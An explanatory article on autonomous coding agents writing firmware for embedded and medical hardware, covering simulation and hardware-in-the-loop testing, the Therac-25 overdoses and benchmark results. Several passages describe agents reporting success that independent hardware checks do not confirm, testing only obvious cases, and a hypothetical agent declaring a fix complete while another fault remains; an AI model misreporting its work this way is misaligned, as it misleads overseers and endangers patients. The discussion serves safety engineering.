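# Autonomous AI coding agents in embedded and medical hardware: reliability limits, hardware testing and the safety case

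## Embedded software, coding agents and radiotherapy machines: the background

Embedded software, or firmware, runs on a computer built into a device and controls the device's hardware. It is used in thermostats, car brakes, insulin pumps and radiotherapy machines, which treat cancer with radiation. People have written it by hand for decades, and coding agents now write some of it. A coding agent is a language model in a program that lets it edit files, run builds and tests, read the results and continue until it ends the run. Some coding agents also load their code onto a circuit board and debug it with instruments. Related agents send commands to laboratory machines or draft radiotherapy plans.

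A medical linear accelerator, or linac, produces the beam in most external radiotherapy. Errors in its control software can kill, as they did in the Therac-25 accidents of 1985 to 1987.

### How firmware differs from other software

Most firmware runs on a microcontroller, a small processor with memory and input and output circuits on one chip. Its peripherals are the sensors, timers, motor drivers, radios and other circuits that it reads or drives. Memory is fixed and small. The sample program in *Build the Project*, a guide from Espressif, which makes the ESP32 microcontroller, prints about 299 kilobytes of free memory after start-up, while a laptop has gigabytes. Firmware that runs out of memory usually has no disk to fall back on, and it may crash or overwrite its own data.

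Firmware also has deadlines. A correct motor command that arrives late can do as much damage as a wrong one. To react quickly, microcontrollers rely on interrupts. When a peripheral sends an interrupt signal, the processor suspends its current work, runs a short routine and then resumes. An interrupt can arrive between almost any two instructions, so two parts of a program may change the same value in an order that the programmer never considered. A fault that depends on the order or timing of events is called a race condition, and it can stay hidden through thousands of test runs.

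An embedded program must set the clocks, assign the pins and configure each sensor before it can take a meaningful reading. The delay before the program starts also varies greatly between chips. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmbedGym*, measured the time from power-on to the first application function at 4 microseconds on a small AVR chip, 0.3 to 2.3 milliseconds on an nRF52840 and 402 to 502 milliseconds on an ESP32-S3. A test that pressed a button 100 milliseconds after power-on would find the program running on the first two chips but not on the ESP32-S3.

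Each chip family has its own toolchain, meaning the compiler, libraries and configuration files for that hardware, and habits learned on one often don't suit another. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* that even a minor configuration mismatch can make a system fail silently. The program compiles, the board starts, and the only symptom is physical, such as a relay clicking at the wrong moment or a motor turning backwards. Espressif's guide describes a mild case, in which the company's tools are set by default for a 40 MHz timing crystal. On a board with a 26 MHz crystal, the same program builds without errors but prints unreadable characters until someone corrects one setting and rebuilds it.

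### One change, from source code to board

Zhao and colleagues give the example of a small correction to a light sensor's firmware. The sensor measures either ordinary light or ultraviolet, and the firmware switches modes by writing a control bit. One line writes the wrong bit, and an engineer changes that line.

The engineer works on a PC, whose processor does not run the microcontroller's instructions, so the source code has to be cross-compiled, or translated for a different machine. In the usual arrangement, described in Espressif's *Getting Started*, the PC holds the toolchain, builds a firmware image and sends it to the board over a USB cable. On an ESP32, the command `idf.py build` produces the application, a bootloader that starts it and a table of where each piece lies in memory. The compiler catches misspelled names and mismatched types, but it cannot check which bit the sensor's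 datasheet assigns to ultraviolet mode, so the old line and the new one both compile.

The next step, flashing, writes the image into the chip's permanent memory. In Espressif's sample log, the flashing tool identifies the chip, erases the old contents, writes a 137,312-byte application in 2.2 seconds, checks the data against a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and resets the board. The hash check confirms that the board holds the bytes the PC sent, but not that the PC sent the right ones.

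Another command, `idf.py monitor`, opens the serial console, which shows text printed by the running program. If the program prints an ultraviolet reading of zero, the correction may have failed, or the room may have no ultraviolet light. To find out which, the engineer has to hold an ultraviolet lamp over the sensor and see whether the reading changes.

Zhao and colleagues rank the checks that an engineer makes after compiling, from the most lenient to the strictest. The program must first boot and run on the chip, then configure and communicate with its peripherals properly, then respond correctly when inputs change, and finally meet timing limits below a millisecond. The lamp tests the response to a changed input. Measuring the timing requires an instrument such as an oscilloscope.

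### Simulation, emulation and hardware-in-the-loop testing

Engineers often cannot test on the finished machine because it does not exist yet, costs too much to break, or emits radiation. Instead, they simulate parts of it in software, and the methods differ in which parts they simulate.

Simulation replaces part of the physical world with a mathematical model, such as a model of a tank that fills at a known rate. Engineers call the physical process being controlled the plant, and control code can run against a simulated plant on an ordinary PC. Emulation reproduces the microcontroller in software, including its instruction set and peripherals, so the same file meant for the board can run on a PC. In hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing, the firmware runs on the real target hardware. Control engineers often connect that hardware to a simulated machine, which sends it electrical signals in place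 of sensors and reads its outputs.

| Method | Program under test | Processor | Peripherals | Machine under control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on a PC | Often recompiled for the PC | None | Modelled or left out | Modelled |
| Emulation | Same file as on the board | Emulated | Modelled | Modelled or left out |
| HIL testing | Same file as on the board | Real | Real, or replaced by electrical signals | Often modelled |
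| Test on the whole machine | Same file as on the board | Real | Real | Real |

The labels vary between fields. *FlexEmu* (2025), a paper on emulating microcontroller peripherals, uses "hardware-in-the-loop" for an almost opposite arrangement from security research, in which a PC emulates the processor and forwards its requests to real peripherals. Experimenters also combine methods. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) run firmware on an emulated ESP32 connected to simulated plants. The firmware and the plants exchange short lines of text, such as level readings and pump commands. The set-up deliberately tests the control logic without the wiring.

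Researchers disagree somewhat about how much the missing hardware matters. Li and colleagues argue that existing emulators model peripherals and timing too poorly to capture many hardware faults, so they tested on physical boards, which took about 100 hours of human checking. Zhao and colleagues, from the same department at Duke University, later built an emulated environment with 41 peripheral models and reported that its results agreed with tests on physical boards for 98.3% of the firmware they sampled. This is good agreement for small sensors, displays, radios and motors, but it may not hold for a machine that nobody has modelled as carefully, because an emulator reproduces only the behaviour its developers included.

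### The loop of a coding agent

A language model by itself usually returns one answer to one request. The program around it, called the harness, supplies tools, sets limits and keeps records. With a harness, the model can read a specification, edit the source code, start a build, read the error messages, revise the code, run tests and repeat the process. García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that this loop suits engineering because most of the effort usually goes into finding out what is wrong with the first draft rather than producing it.

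A text-based harness can pass a compiler error straight to the model, but the agent can act on a faulty voltage on a pin, a late pulse or a motor running backwards only if an instrument turns the fault into words or numbers. *LoopHIL* (2026), which connects agents to a bench of wireless devices, does this with a fixed set of tools that compile and flash the firmware, read the instruments and return structured results, including errors when a build fails or the bench rejects a command. The agent may write its own analysis scripts, but these run in a sandbox without access to the USB or serial ports, so every action on a device passes through tools with safety checks.

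Zhao and colleagues' light sensor example shows how an agent can miss a fault when the text it receives is uninformative. The agent wrote the faulty control bit. With only compiler messages, it submitted the broken firmware immediately because the build reported no errors. With the serial console added, it still missed the fault, because the output showed zero ultraviolet and plenty of ordinary light, as a working sensor would indoors. The agent found the fault only when it could set the emulated light levels itself. It raised the ultraviolet input to 1,500, still read zero two seconds later, corrected the bit and repeated the test.

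The pattern held over 598 tasks and eight models. With compiler feedback alone, 99.7% of the programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed when they ran. Letting agents read the console barely helped, because they repaired 7.1% of the tasks but broke 6.1% that had passed before, apparently misled by the output of idle sensors. When agents could also change inputs and inspect the hardware's state, the overall pass rate rose from about 80% with the compiler alone to 89.1%.

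Better instruments do not determine which tests an agent chooses to run. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that an agent can write passing tests for the obvious cases of a pump controller, low and high water levels, but never test what happens when the sensor stops sending data. The agent then stops and reports success. An unsupported claim is a success that an agent reports but an independent check of the hardware does not confirm. For this reason, experimenters usually grade an agent's firmware with tests the agent has not seen.

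### How a linac works

A linac uses microwaves to accelerate electrons along a straight, evacuated tube. The *COMP report*, a Canadian quality-control guideline, gives their energy as 4 to 25 million electronvolts. For X-ray treatment, the electrons strike a metal target, which gives off X-rays as it slows them. The parts beyond the target are in much the same order on most machines. *Accelerated and standardized commissioning of a robotic RadioSurgery system using a hybrid golden beam data model*, a 2026 paper on a robot-mounted linac, lists a tungsten target, a primary collimator, a monitor chamber, an intermediate collimator and a final collimator. Collimators are heavy metal parts that confine the beam. The final one shapes the beam to the tumour, and some versions do this with many thin leaves that move independently.

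The monitor chamber measures the radiation passing through it in monitor units, and the control system switches off the beam when the count reaches the number in the plan. Clinics usually calibrate the chamber so that one unit corresponds to one centigray of dose at a reference point. The robot-mounted machine delivers up to 1,000 units a minute. At that rate, under reference conditions, a common session dose of 2 gray takes 12 seconds, which gives a person at the console little time to notice that something is wrong.

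Many linacs can also treat patients with the electrons themselves. To do this, the machine must move the target out of the beam and greatly reduce the electron current, because X-ray treatment needs a much stronger current to make up for the energy lost in the target. Running the full X-ray current with no target in its path is a hazard, meaning a machine state that can lead to harm.

Designers guard against such states with interlocks, which block a dangerous action unless specified conditions are met. An interlock may be hardware, such as a switch on the target's carriage that cuts power to the beam, or software, such as code that compares the target's reported position with the selected mode. Other interlocks stop the beam when someone opens the treatment room door or when two dose monitors give conflicting readings.

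### From prescription to delivery

A linac delivers a treatment plan prepared in advance for each patient. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* describes the usual workflow. A radiation oncologist, the physician in charge, first writes a prescription. Staff then carry out a "simulation", which in radiotherapy means positioning the patient as for treatment and taking a scan, not simulating hardware. Next they outline the tumour and the organs to spare, and create the plan with a treatment planning system, software that computes how the linac should deliver the prescribed dose. The guideline warns that a mistake in the simulation can pass into the later steps.

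Several people check the plan before any beam comes on. *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to generate an initial plan check checklist* describes a clinic with a typical division of labour. A dosimetrist, a specialist in planning, produces the plan, and the oncologist reviews it. The dosimetrist then exports it to the oncology information system, the department's database of treatments, where the oncologist approves it and a physicist checks it a second time. The system blocks treatment until the oncologist has approved the prescription and both the oncologist and the physicist have approved the plan. This is also a software interlock, but it checks only that the approvals are present, not whether the plan is good. Staff then position the patient, verify the set-up and deliver the dose, normally over many sessions.

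### Agent as developer, agent as operator

An AI agent can act as a developer or an operator. As a developer, it writes or changes a machine's software before release and has no part in running the machine. As an operator, it issues commands or settings to a machine while it is in use.

*Monitoring electron energies during FLASH irradiations*, a paper on very rapid dose delivery, describes a research linac controlled and monitored entirely through a microcontroller. The linac fires 25 to 300 pulses a second, and a session may be a single pulse, a set number of pulses or a run that lasts until someone presses stop. An agent acting as developer might rewrite the firmware that counts the pulses, while an agent acting as operator might choose the number of pulses for a session and start it. The paper involves no agent in either role, and the machine does not treat patients.

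An agent's work can be tested more fully before use when the agent acts as a developer than when it acts as an operator. A developer's mistake, such as a counter that misses a pulse when an interrupt arrives at the wrong moment, is present in every session until someone finds it. But the firmware is finished before it is used, so engineers can review it, run it on a test bench for weeks and refuse to release it. An operator's mistake may affect only one session, but nobody can test the command in advance because the agent produces it on the spot. Protection therefore has to come from limits that hold whatever the agent sends, or from a person who approves each command. An agent that drafts a treatment plan counts as an operator because its output is settings for a machine in clinical use, though the clinic has to approve the draft before treatment.

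For either role, engineers have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Test results for firmware that an agent wrote can serve as evidence about that firmware, but they provide very little evidence about how safely the same agent would operate the machine.

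## The Therac-25 accidents, 1985 to 1987

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 linear accelerator in late 1982. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits, company letters and the files of American and Canadian regulators. *Medical Devices*, Leveson's later version of the same account, points out that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. Much about how AECL developed the software remains unknown.

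### The machine and its software

The Therac-25 offered both X-ray and electron treatment, and a turntable in its head rotated the right equipment into the beam. Electron treatment used scanning magnets to spread the narrow beam to a safe concentration. X-ray treatment used a metal target and a cone-shaped filter that evened out the beam. The beam current for X-rays was about 100 times that for electron treatment, so the machine's basic hazard was a turntable in the wrong position. In a third position, the field-light position, a mirror and a lamp showed staff where the beam would fall, and the beam itself was supposed to stay off.

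A PDP-11 minicomputer moved the turntable, read its position from three switches and turned the beam on and off. One programmer wrote the software in assembly language over several years, starting from the code of the older Therac-6. The program ran several tasks concurrently, which exchanged information through shared variables. Nothing prevented one task from changing a value while another was relying on it. Earlier machines in the series had hardware interlocks for the turntable and the scanning magnets. AECL chose not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and used software checks instead.

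When the software detected an error, it either suspended the treatment, which forced the operator to reset the machine, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could press "P" to proceed, up to five times. Pauses were common, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many error messages consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain.

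### Six overdoses

The table gives the doses that physicists and AECL staff estimated afterwards, against the usual 2 gray or so per session.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose | Outcome | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 150 to 200 gray, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 130 to 170 gray | Died of her cancer; would have needed a new hip | Unknown, possibly the rollover |
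| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure; below the 1987 dose | Skin ulcer, surgery, minor disability | Unknown |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 165 to 250 gray | Paralysis; died after five months | Editing race |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 250 gray when AECL re-created the fault | Died after three weeks | Editing race |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 80 to 100 gray | Died in April 1987 | Rollover |

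At Hamilton the machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P", which was standard practice, and the machine shut down again with the same message. The operator pressed "P" four times before the machine suspended the treatment. A hospital technician found nothing wrong, and the clinic treated six more patients that day.

The first Tyler accident is the best documented. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, and pressed the return key several times to keep the other values. The screen displayed "beam ready" and she turned the beam on. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and showed 6 monitor units delivered out of 202, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when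 a second burst hit him. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

The machine showed the operator an underdose when the patient had received an overdose, because the beam had saturated the ion chambers that monitored the dose. Beyond a certain intensity, an ion chamber's reading stops rising with the dose.

### The editing race

Three weeks later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 came up again. She remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked together until they could reproduce the message. They found that it depended on how fast they made the edits. Hager needed some practice to type fast enough. An AECL engineer who tried the next day couldn't reproduce the message until Hager told him to type faster.

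AECL later described the fault to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Leveson and Turner simplify that description and warn that it leaves some questions open. The sequence was roughly as follows.

1. The operator typed "x". The keyboard task stored the mode and energy in a two-byte shared variable.
2. The data-entry routine read one of the two bytes, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which steer the beam. This took about 8 seconds, because the software set several magnets and waited after each.
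3. Within those 8 seconds the operator moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen, went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom. The keyboard task updated the shared variable. A separate task read the other byte and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The waiting routine should have noticed the edit and made the data-entry routine start again. But it looked for edits only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared that flag itself at the end of the first wait. It ignored any edit made during the later waits.
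5. The data-entry routine then checked whether the operator had finished. The variable it consulted recorded only that the cursor had reached the command line at some point, and the software moved on to the next phase.

The screen now showed an electron treatment and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam settings were still those for X-rays. No part of the software checked for this mismatch. AECL's repair moved the instruction that cleared the flag to the point where all the magnets were set, and added a variable that recorded whether the cursor was still away from the command line.

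### The rollover

The second accident at Yakima had a different cause, which Leveson and Turner call fairly well established. After the prescription was entered, the software ran a set-up routine several hundred times per treatment while it waited for the rest of the machine. Each pass added one to a shared variable named Class3, and any value other than zero meant that the turntable's position still needed checking. A separate task read Class3 and skipped the check if the value was zero. Otherwise, it checked the turntable and blocked the beam if the position was wrong.

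The variable Class3 occupied one byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 gave 0. As a result, the variable was zero on every 256th pass, and the software did not check the turntable.

On 17 January 1987, the operator had turned the turntable to the field-light position to line up the patient. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved the turntable to the treatment position, at a moment when Class3 was zero. The software turned on the full 25 MeV beam with no target in place and no scanning, and the mirror scattered it over the patient's chest. The prescribed dose for the day was 0.86 gray. AECL corrected the fault by setting Class3 to a fixed value on each pass instead of adding to it.

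### How many tests would have found it

Suppose a tester puts the turntable in the field-light position, gives the "set" command at a random moment and checks whether the beam can come on. If each try has a 1 in 256 chance of meeting the zero, the chance of missing the fault in *n* tries is (255/256)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must fall to 0.05 or less:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln (255/256) ≈ 765.4

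So the tester needs 766 tries, or 1,177 for a 99% chance of seeing the fault. After 256 tries, the chance is only about 63%.

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, so the tester cannot predict the count in Class3 at one try from the count at the previous one. A person pressing a button by hand would come close to this, but an automated test might not. A script that always gives the command after the same number of passes will meet the zero every time or, far more probably, never, so running it ten thousand times adds nothing. A script that shifts the command by one pass at each try is certain to find the fault within 256 tries, which is faster and surer than random testing.

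The figure of 1 in 256 is a simplification. The Tyler clinic alone had treated more than 500 patients, most of them presumably over many sessions, before its first known accident. If every session had carried that risk, clinics would probably have encountered the fault often. Either many sessions did not use the field light or the dangerous moment was shorter than one pass, and in both cases revealing the fault would have taken far more than 766 ordinary treatments. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Most of those hours would not have tested for this fault, because skipping the check does no harm when the turntable is already in the right place.

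### Why the Therac-20 hurt nobody

AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-20, which also offered both X-rays and electrons. Its software came from the Therac-6 as well, and AECL's engineers reused some of the Therac-20's electron routines in the Therac-25. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, tried to find out whether his Therac-20 had the same fault.

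Borger's Therac-20 in Chicago was used for teaching. It had long blown fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started on it, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble would disappear for months. Borger worked out that beginners made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses. The cause was the same editing fault that had killed two people in Tyler, Texas. On the Therac-20, however, independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam and kept the beam from turning on when the scanning was wrong, so the fault only blew fuses.

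*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017), written thirty years after the accidents, concludes that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, and that a record of safe use on one machine does not carry over to another. Years of harmless operation on the Therac-20 were evidence about the software and its interlocks together, but AECL kept part of the software and dropped the interlocks. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until the fault turned up in both machines. Leveson and Turner write that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and should never design a dangerous machine so that one software error can cause an accident.

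### How AECL calculated the risk and answered complaints

In March 1983 AECL analysed the safety of the Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysts assumed that testing had already reduced programming errors, left out any that remained, and attributed computer errors to faulty hardware and random disturbances such as alpha particles. The tree did assign a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode". The report justified neither number, and an error very close to selecting the wrong mode later happened twice in three weeks at Tyler.

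AECL's engineers also looked first for a hardware fault at Hamilton. They could not reproduce the malfunction, but they suspected one of the turntable switches and redesigned the switch system to tolerate a single failure. AECL then told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", while admitting to the FDA that it could only suspect the cause. When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff considered chemotherapy as a possible cause and X-rayed her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that, given the claimed improvement in safety, they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault.

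Clinics that asked AECL about overdoses got confident denials. Tim Still, the physicist at Marietta, asked in 1985 whether the machine could deliver electrons without scanning the beam, and AECL's engineers called back three days later and said it could not. In February 1986 the company sent Yakima two pages of technical reasons why an overdose was impossible. It added that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it knew about the Hamilton accident and the Marietta patient had already sued. Hager said that after the first Tyler accident, AECL's staff suggested an electrical fault in the building and told him they knew of no overexposures. An independent firm found no electrical problem. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second Tyler patient received his overdose on 11 April.

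Leveson reports the same pattern from thirty years of investigating accidents that involved software. In every case she had worked on or read about, someone had used a calculated probability to persuade decision makers that the accident could not happen.

### What the regulators required

Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau acted before the FDA did. In November 1985, after the Hamilton accident, it asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment, so that operators could not continue by pressing "P". AECL reduced the permitted retries from five to three. The bureau also asked for an independent interlock on the turntable. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had already proposed a potentiometer, a simple electrical sensor that would report the turntable's position independently of the computer, and the clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January 1986. AECL had installed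 neither the interlock nor the sensor when the Tyler accidents happened.

Before the Therac-25 went on sale, the FDA had required only a premarket notification, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. After the accidents in Tyler, AECL sent users a letter telling them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape its contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or its dangers. On 2 May 1986 it declared the machine defective and demanded a corrective action plan.

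The plan went through five revisions. The FDA repeatedly asked for a software test plan, and AECL answered that no single one existed because people had tested hardware and software "separately and together over many years". The agency also insisted that AECL repeat rigorous tests after every software change, which the company had not intended to do. When the test results for the editing repair arrived, a reviewer noticed that they showed the opposite of what AECL claimed. The company explained that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

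The second Yakima accident led the FDA to change its approach. In February 1987 the agency had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment with the machine, and it required a hardware interlock on the turntable. In an internal memo, the agency conceded that it could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The final plan of July 1987 included the potentiometer, a circuit that shut off the beam after a single abnormally strong pulse independently of the software, readable error messages and more than twenty software changes. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes already planned after Tyler would have prevented the death at Yakima if they had been in place. If he was right, the shut-off circuit is the most likely reason, since nobody had yet found the fault in Class3.

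AECL also hired an outside consultant to read the code for the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no faulty path through the code that controlled scanning and energy selection, but could not be highly confident in that code because it was complex, it used many variables and there was limited time to read it. AECL therefore backed up both functions with interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

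### What a coding agent might catch, introduce or miss

AECL refused to release the source code to users, so any account of how a coding agent would have handled it is inference. The rollover looks like the easier fault to catch, because it involves only a few lines and using a one-byte counter as a yes-or-no flag is a recognisable mistake. An agent reviewing the routine could plausibly flag it without running anything. With a test bench, it could try all 256 values of the counter in an afternoon, provided it varied the timing in steps.

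The editing race would probably be harder for an agent to find, because the logic runs across several tasks, each of which looks reasonable alone. An agent's test script would also type at an unusual speed. If it made the whole correction within a few milliseconds, the edit could fall inside the first magnet's wait, when the software still noticed changes, and the test would pass. If it waited for the screen to update after each key, it might be as slow as the AECL engineer who did not see the fault. The agent would have to vary the pauses over several seconds to find it. The 2026 experiments with pump controllers suggest that agents do not reliably test beyond the obvious cases.

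The agent would also need trustworthy readings of the turntable and beam current, separate from the console. The Therac-25's console showed the corrected mode, "beam ready" and a low dose. An agent that read only the console could make the same mistake as the one that accepted a zero ultraviolet reading from a broken light sensor. A simulated bench could also mislead the agent. If the simulation's developers had left out the saturation of the ion chambers, the simulated console would show an enormous dose, and the agent would have no reason to suspect that the real one shows an underdose.

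An agent could introduce either fault as easily as a person could. Code that increments a variable instead of assigning it a value, or clears a flag one routine too early, compiles and passes nearly every test. An agent told only to eliminate Malfunction 54 could repair the editing code, rerun the failing test and report success without fixing the Class3 fault.

Some of the most important decisions would not have looked like faults to an agent. Before AECL installed the first machine, operators complained that entering the treatment data took too long, so the company let them copy values by pressing return. An agent would have carried out that request correctly. AECL also decided to do without hardware interlocks before most of the code was written, and testing the software against its specification would not have shown that this was a problem. Leveson argues that nearly all accidents involving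 software come from flawed requirements rather than coding errors, and that most standards for safety-critical software still concentrate on coding. An agent asked for a hazard analysis might point out the missing interlocks, but someone would still have to pay to add them.

The accidents are weak evidence about how often agents make such mistakes, because a person wrote this code and no one has established which faults injured the first three patients. They also had causes that better code would not have removed, whether a person or an agent wrote it. AECL had no working procedure for following up reports of injuries. Leveson and Turner think Still's first phone call from Marietta, in 1985, should have led to an extensive investigation. AECL did not carry one out, and five of the six overdoses came after that call.

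## Firmware written by an agent and run on real boards

Li and colleagues measured something close to how often an agent would write faulty firmware, which the Therac-25 accidents cannot show. They had a language model write firmware for small boards, loaded each program onto a real board, and had a person watch what the board did.

### The tasks and the agent

The IoT-SkillsBench test set contains 42 tasks. Twelve use one simple part, such as an LED that blinks "SOS" in Morse code. Sixteen need a communication protocol, for example to read an accelerometer over a bus (a few shared wires on which chips exchange data). Fourteen combine several parts. In one, the program reads a password from a keypad and switches a relay to unlock a box.

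Each task had to work on three boards, each with its own framework, the libraries and build tools a program uses to access the hardware. The Arduino Mega uses the Arduino framework, which hides most hardware details and is very popular with hobbyists. The ESP32-S3 uses Espressif's ESP-IDF, and the nRF52840 board uses Zephyr, a real-time operating system. ESP-IDF and Zephyr are both common in commercial products.

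Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the firmware, under three conditions. In the first, it had only the task and the pin assignments. In the other two, it also had skills, which are short notes of expert knowledge that an agent reads before or during a task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the skills for one of these conditions, and embedded-systems experts wrote them for the other.

The agent worked in a single pass. One call to the model picked the relevant skills, a second wrote the program, and a third step packaged it into a project with the necessary build files. The agent never saw a compiler message or any output from the board. Li and colleagues deliberately left out a coding agent's usual feedback loop to isolate the effect of the skills.

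The researchers ran every combination of task, board and condition five times, producing 1,890 programs. If they checked all of them, their 100 hours of human checking averaged about three minutes per program. In that time a person can notice a blank display or a relay that never clicks, but would very probably miss a fault like the overflow in the Therac-25's one-byte counter. "Correct" in these results therefore means only that a person saw the expected behaviour.

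### Results on the first attempt

| Skills | Framework | Did not compile or flash | Ran but misbehaved | Correct first time | Correct at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Arduino | 3 | 2 | 37 | 42 |
| None | ESP-IDF | 5 | 11 | 26 | 31 |
| None | Zephyr | 3 | 15 | 24 | 28 |
| None | All (126) | 11 | 28 | 87 | 101 |
| Model-written | Arduino | 2 | 1 | 39 | 41 |
| Model-written | ESP-IDF | 1 | 15 | 26 | 27 |
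| Model-written | Zephyr | 4 | 19 | 19 | 27 |
| Model-written | All (126) | 7 | 35 | 84 | 95 |
| Expert | Arduino | 0 | 1 | 41 | 42 |
| Expert | ESP-IDF | 0 | 2 | 40 | 41 |
| Expert | Zephyr | 0 | 3 | 39 | 41 |
| Expert | All (126) | 0 | 6 | 120 | 124 |

The paper's text mostly quotes the last column, which makes the agent look better than it is, because an engineer who receives five programs has to test them to find the one that works. In one place, the text also wrongly reports that the agent without skills solved eight of the 14 hardest ESP-IDF tasks, while the table shows seven.

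Without skills, the agent solved 87 of 126 tasks (69%) on the first try: 34 of 36 single-part tasks, 33 of 48 protocol tasks and 20 of 42 combined tasks. Of the 39 failures, 28 compiled, loaded and ran, but the hardware did the wrong thing, or the program hung or kept restarting. So about one in four of the programs that compiled did not work.

Retrying helped less than one might expect. If each attempt had an independent 31% chance of failing, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.31⁵, or about 0.3%, so fewer than one of the 126 tasks would be expected to fail every time. Instead, 25 did, 14 of them on Zephyr. The failures were concentrated in particular tasks, as one would expect if the model lacked some piece of knowledge rather than making careless slips.

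### What the model did not know

Li and colleagues suggest that the model did badly on Zephyr because its training data contained far less Zephyr code than Arduino or ESP-IDF code. They did not test this, and Zephyr is also harder to use because programmers must describe the wiring in a separate file called a devicetree. Zhao and colleagues compared frameworks on the same emulated chip. Across eight models with only compiler feedback, Zephyr programs passed 12.3 percentage points less often than Arduino programs on the nRF52840. The gap was 41 points for Muse Glimmer 30B, a small open-weight model, but only three for GPT-6.1 Sol. A stronger model may know more Zephyr or cope better with complicated frameworks, and the comparison can't separate the two.

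The IoT-SkillsBench paper describes only two failures individually. The expert skills are the best guide to the rest, because experts wrote them after seeing what went wrong. One skill covers polarity: some LEDs and relays switch on when a pin's voltage is high, others when it is low. In Zephyr, the programmer should record this in the devicetree, and the program should then set the pin only to "on" or "off". A program that assumes "on" means a high voltage still compiles, but with a relay that switches on at low voltage, it would leave the box unlocked until somebody typed the correct password.

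Another skill, for ESP-IDF, tells the agent to set up the chip's internal resistors explicitly, because an input pin with no defined voltage "floats", picking up stray signals and reading high or low at random. If a pin must start high or low, the agent should set its level immediately after configuring it, before waiting for other parts to power up. Otherwise, the attached part may receive an unintended command during the wait.

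A similar problem occurs when a loop checks a pin from time to time, because it can miss a pulse shorter than 5 milliseconds. The skill specifies an interrupt instead. A person testing the faulty version with an ordinary button press would see nothing wrong, because the press lasts much longer.

Zhao and colleagues describe a bus fault in firmware that GPT-6 Luna wrote for an electronic compass. The firmware read the sensor's x and y values but never its z value. According to the datasheet, the sensor holds its readings until the program has read all three, so the heading should freeze at the first measurement. It froze in the emulator, but the same firmware appeared to work on the physical board because the board carried a compatible copy of the sensor that does not hold its readings.

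Zhao and colleagues tried 60 programs on both the emulator and real boards. The results differed only for the compass, whose faulty firmware failed on the emulator but passed on a real board fitted with a copy of the original sensor. Testing on hardware covers only the particular parts on the bench, so a manufacturer that tested with the copy and later bought the original sensor would ship a compass that did not turn.

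### Skills written by a model

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote its skills from memory, without datasheets, documentation or error logs. With these skills, the agent got 84 tasks right the first time, against 87 without any. That difference could easily be chance, but the kind of failure also changed. Compile failures fell from 11 to seven, while programs that ran incorrectly rose from 28 to 35. On ESP-IDF, the number correct stayed at 26, with four fewer compile failures and four more programs that ran incorrectly. This change is worse for an engineer, because compile errors appear immediately, while a fault on a running board may go unnoticed until much later.

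The largest drop was on Zephyr's protocol tasks, from ten correct to four. Li and colleagues think the model-written skills reinforced wrong assumptions about the platform. This is plausible because the call that wrote the program received the chosen skills as "applicable standards", so one model's mistake would reach the next as a rule to follow. However, the paper does not quote an incorrect skill, so readers cannot check the explanation against an example. The model-written skills were also much longer, bringing the input to between 8,500 and 9,500 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with 650 to 2,900 for the expert skills and about 300 with none.

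### How much the expert result proves

With expert skills, the agent got 120 of 126 programs (95%) right on the first attempt. Every program compiled, so the compiler caught none of the six failures.

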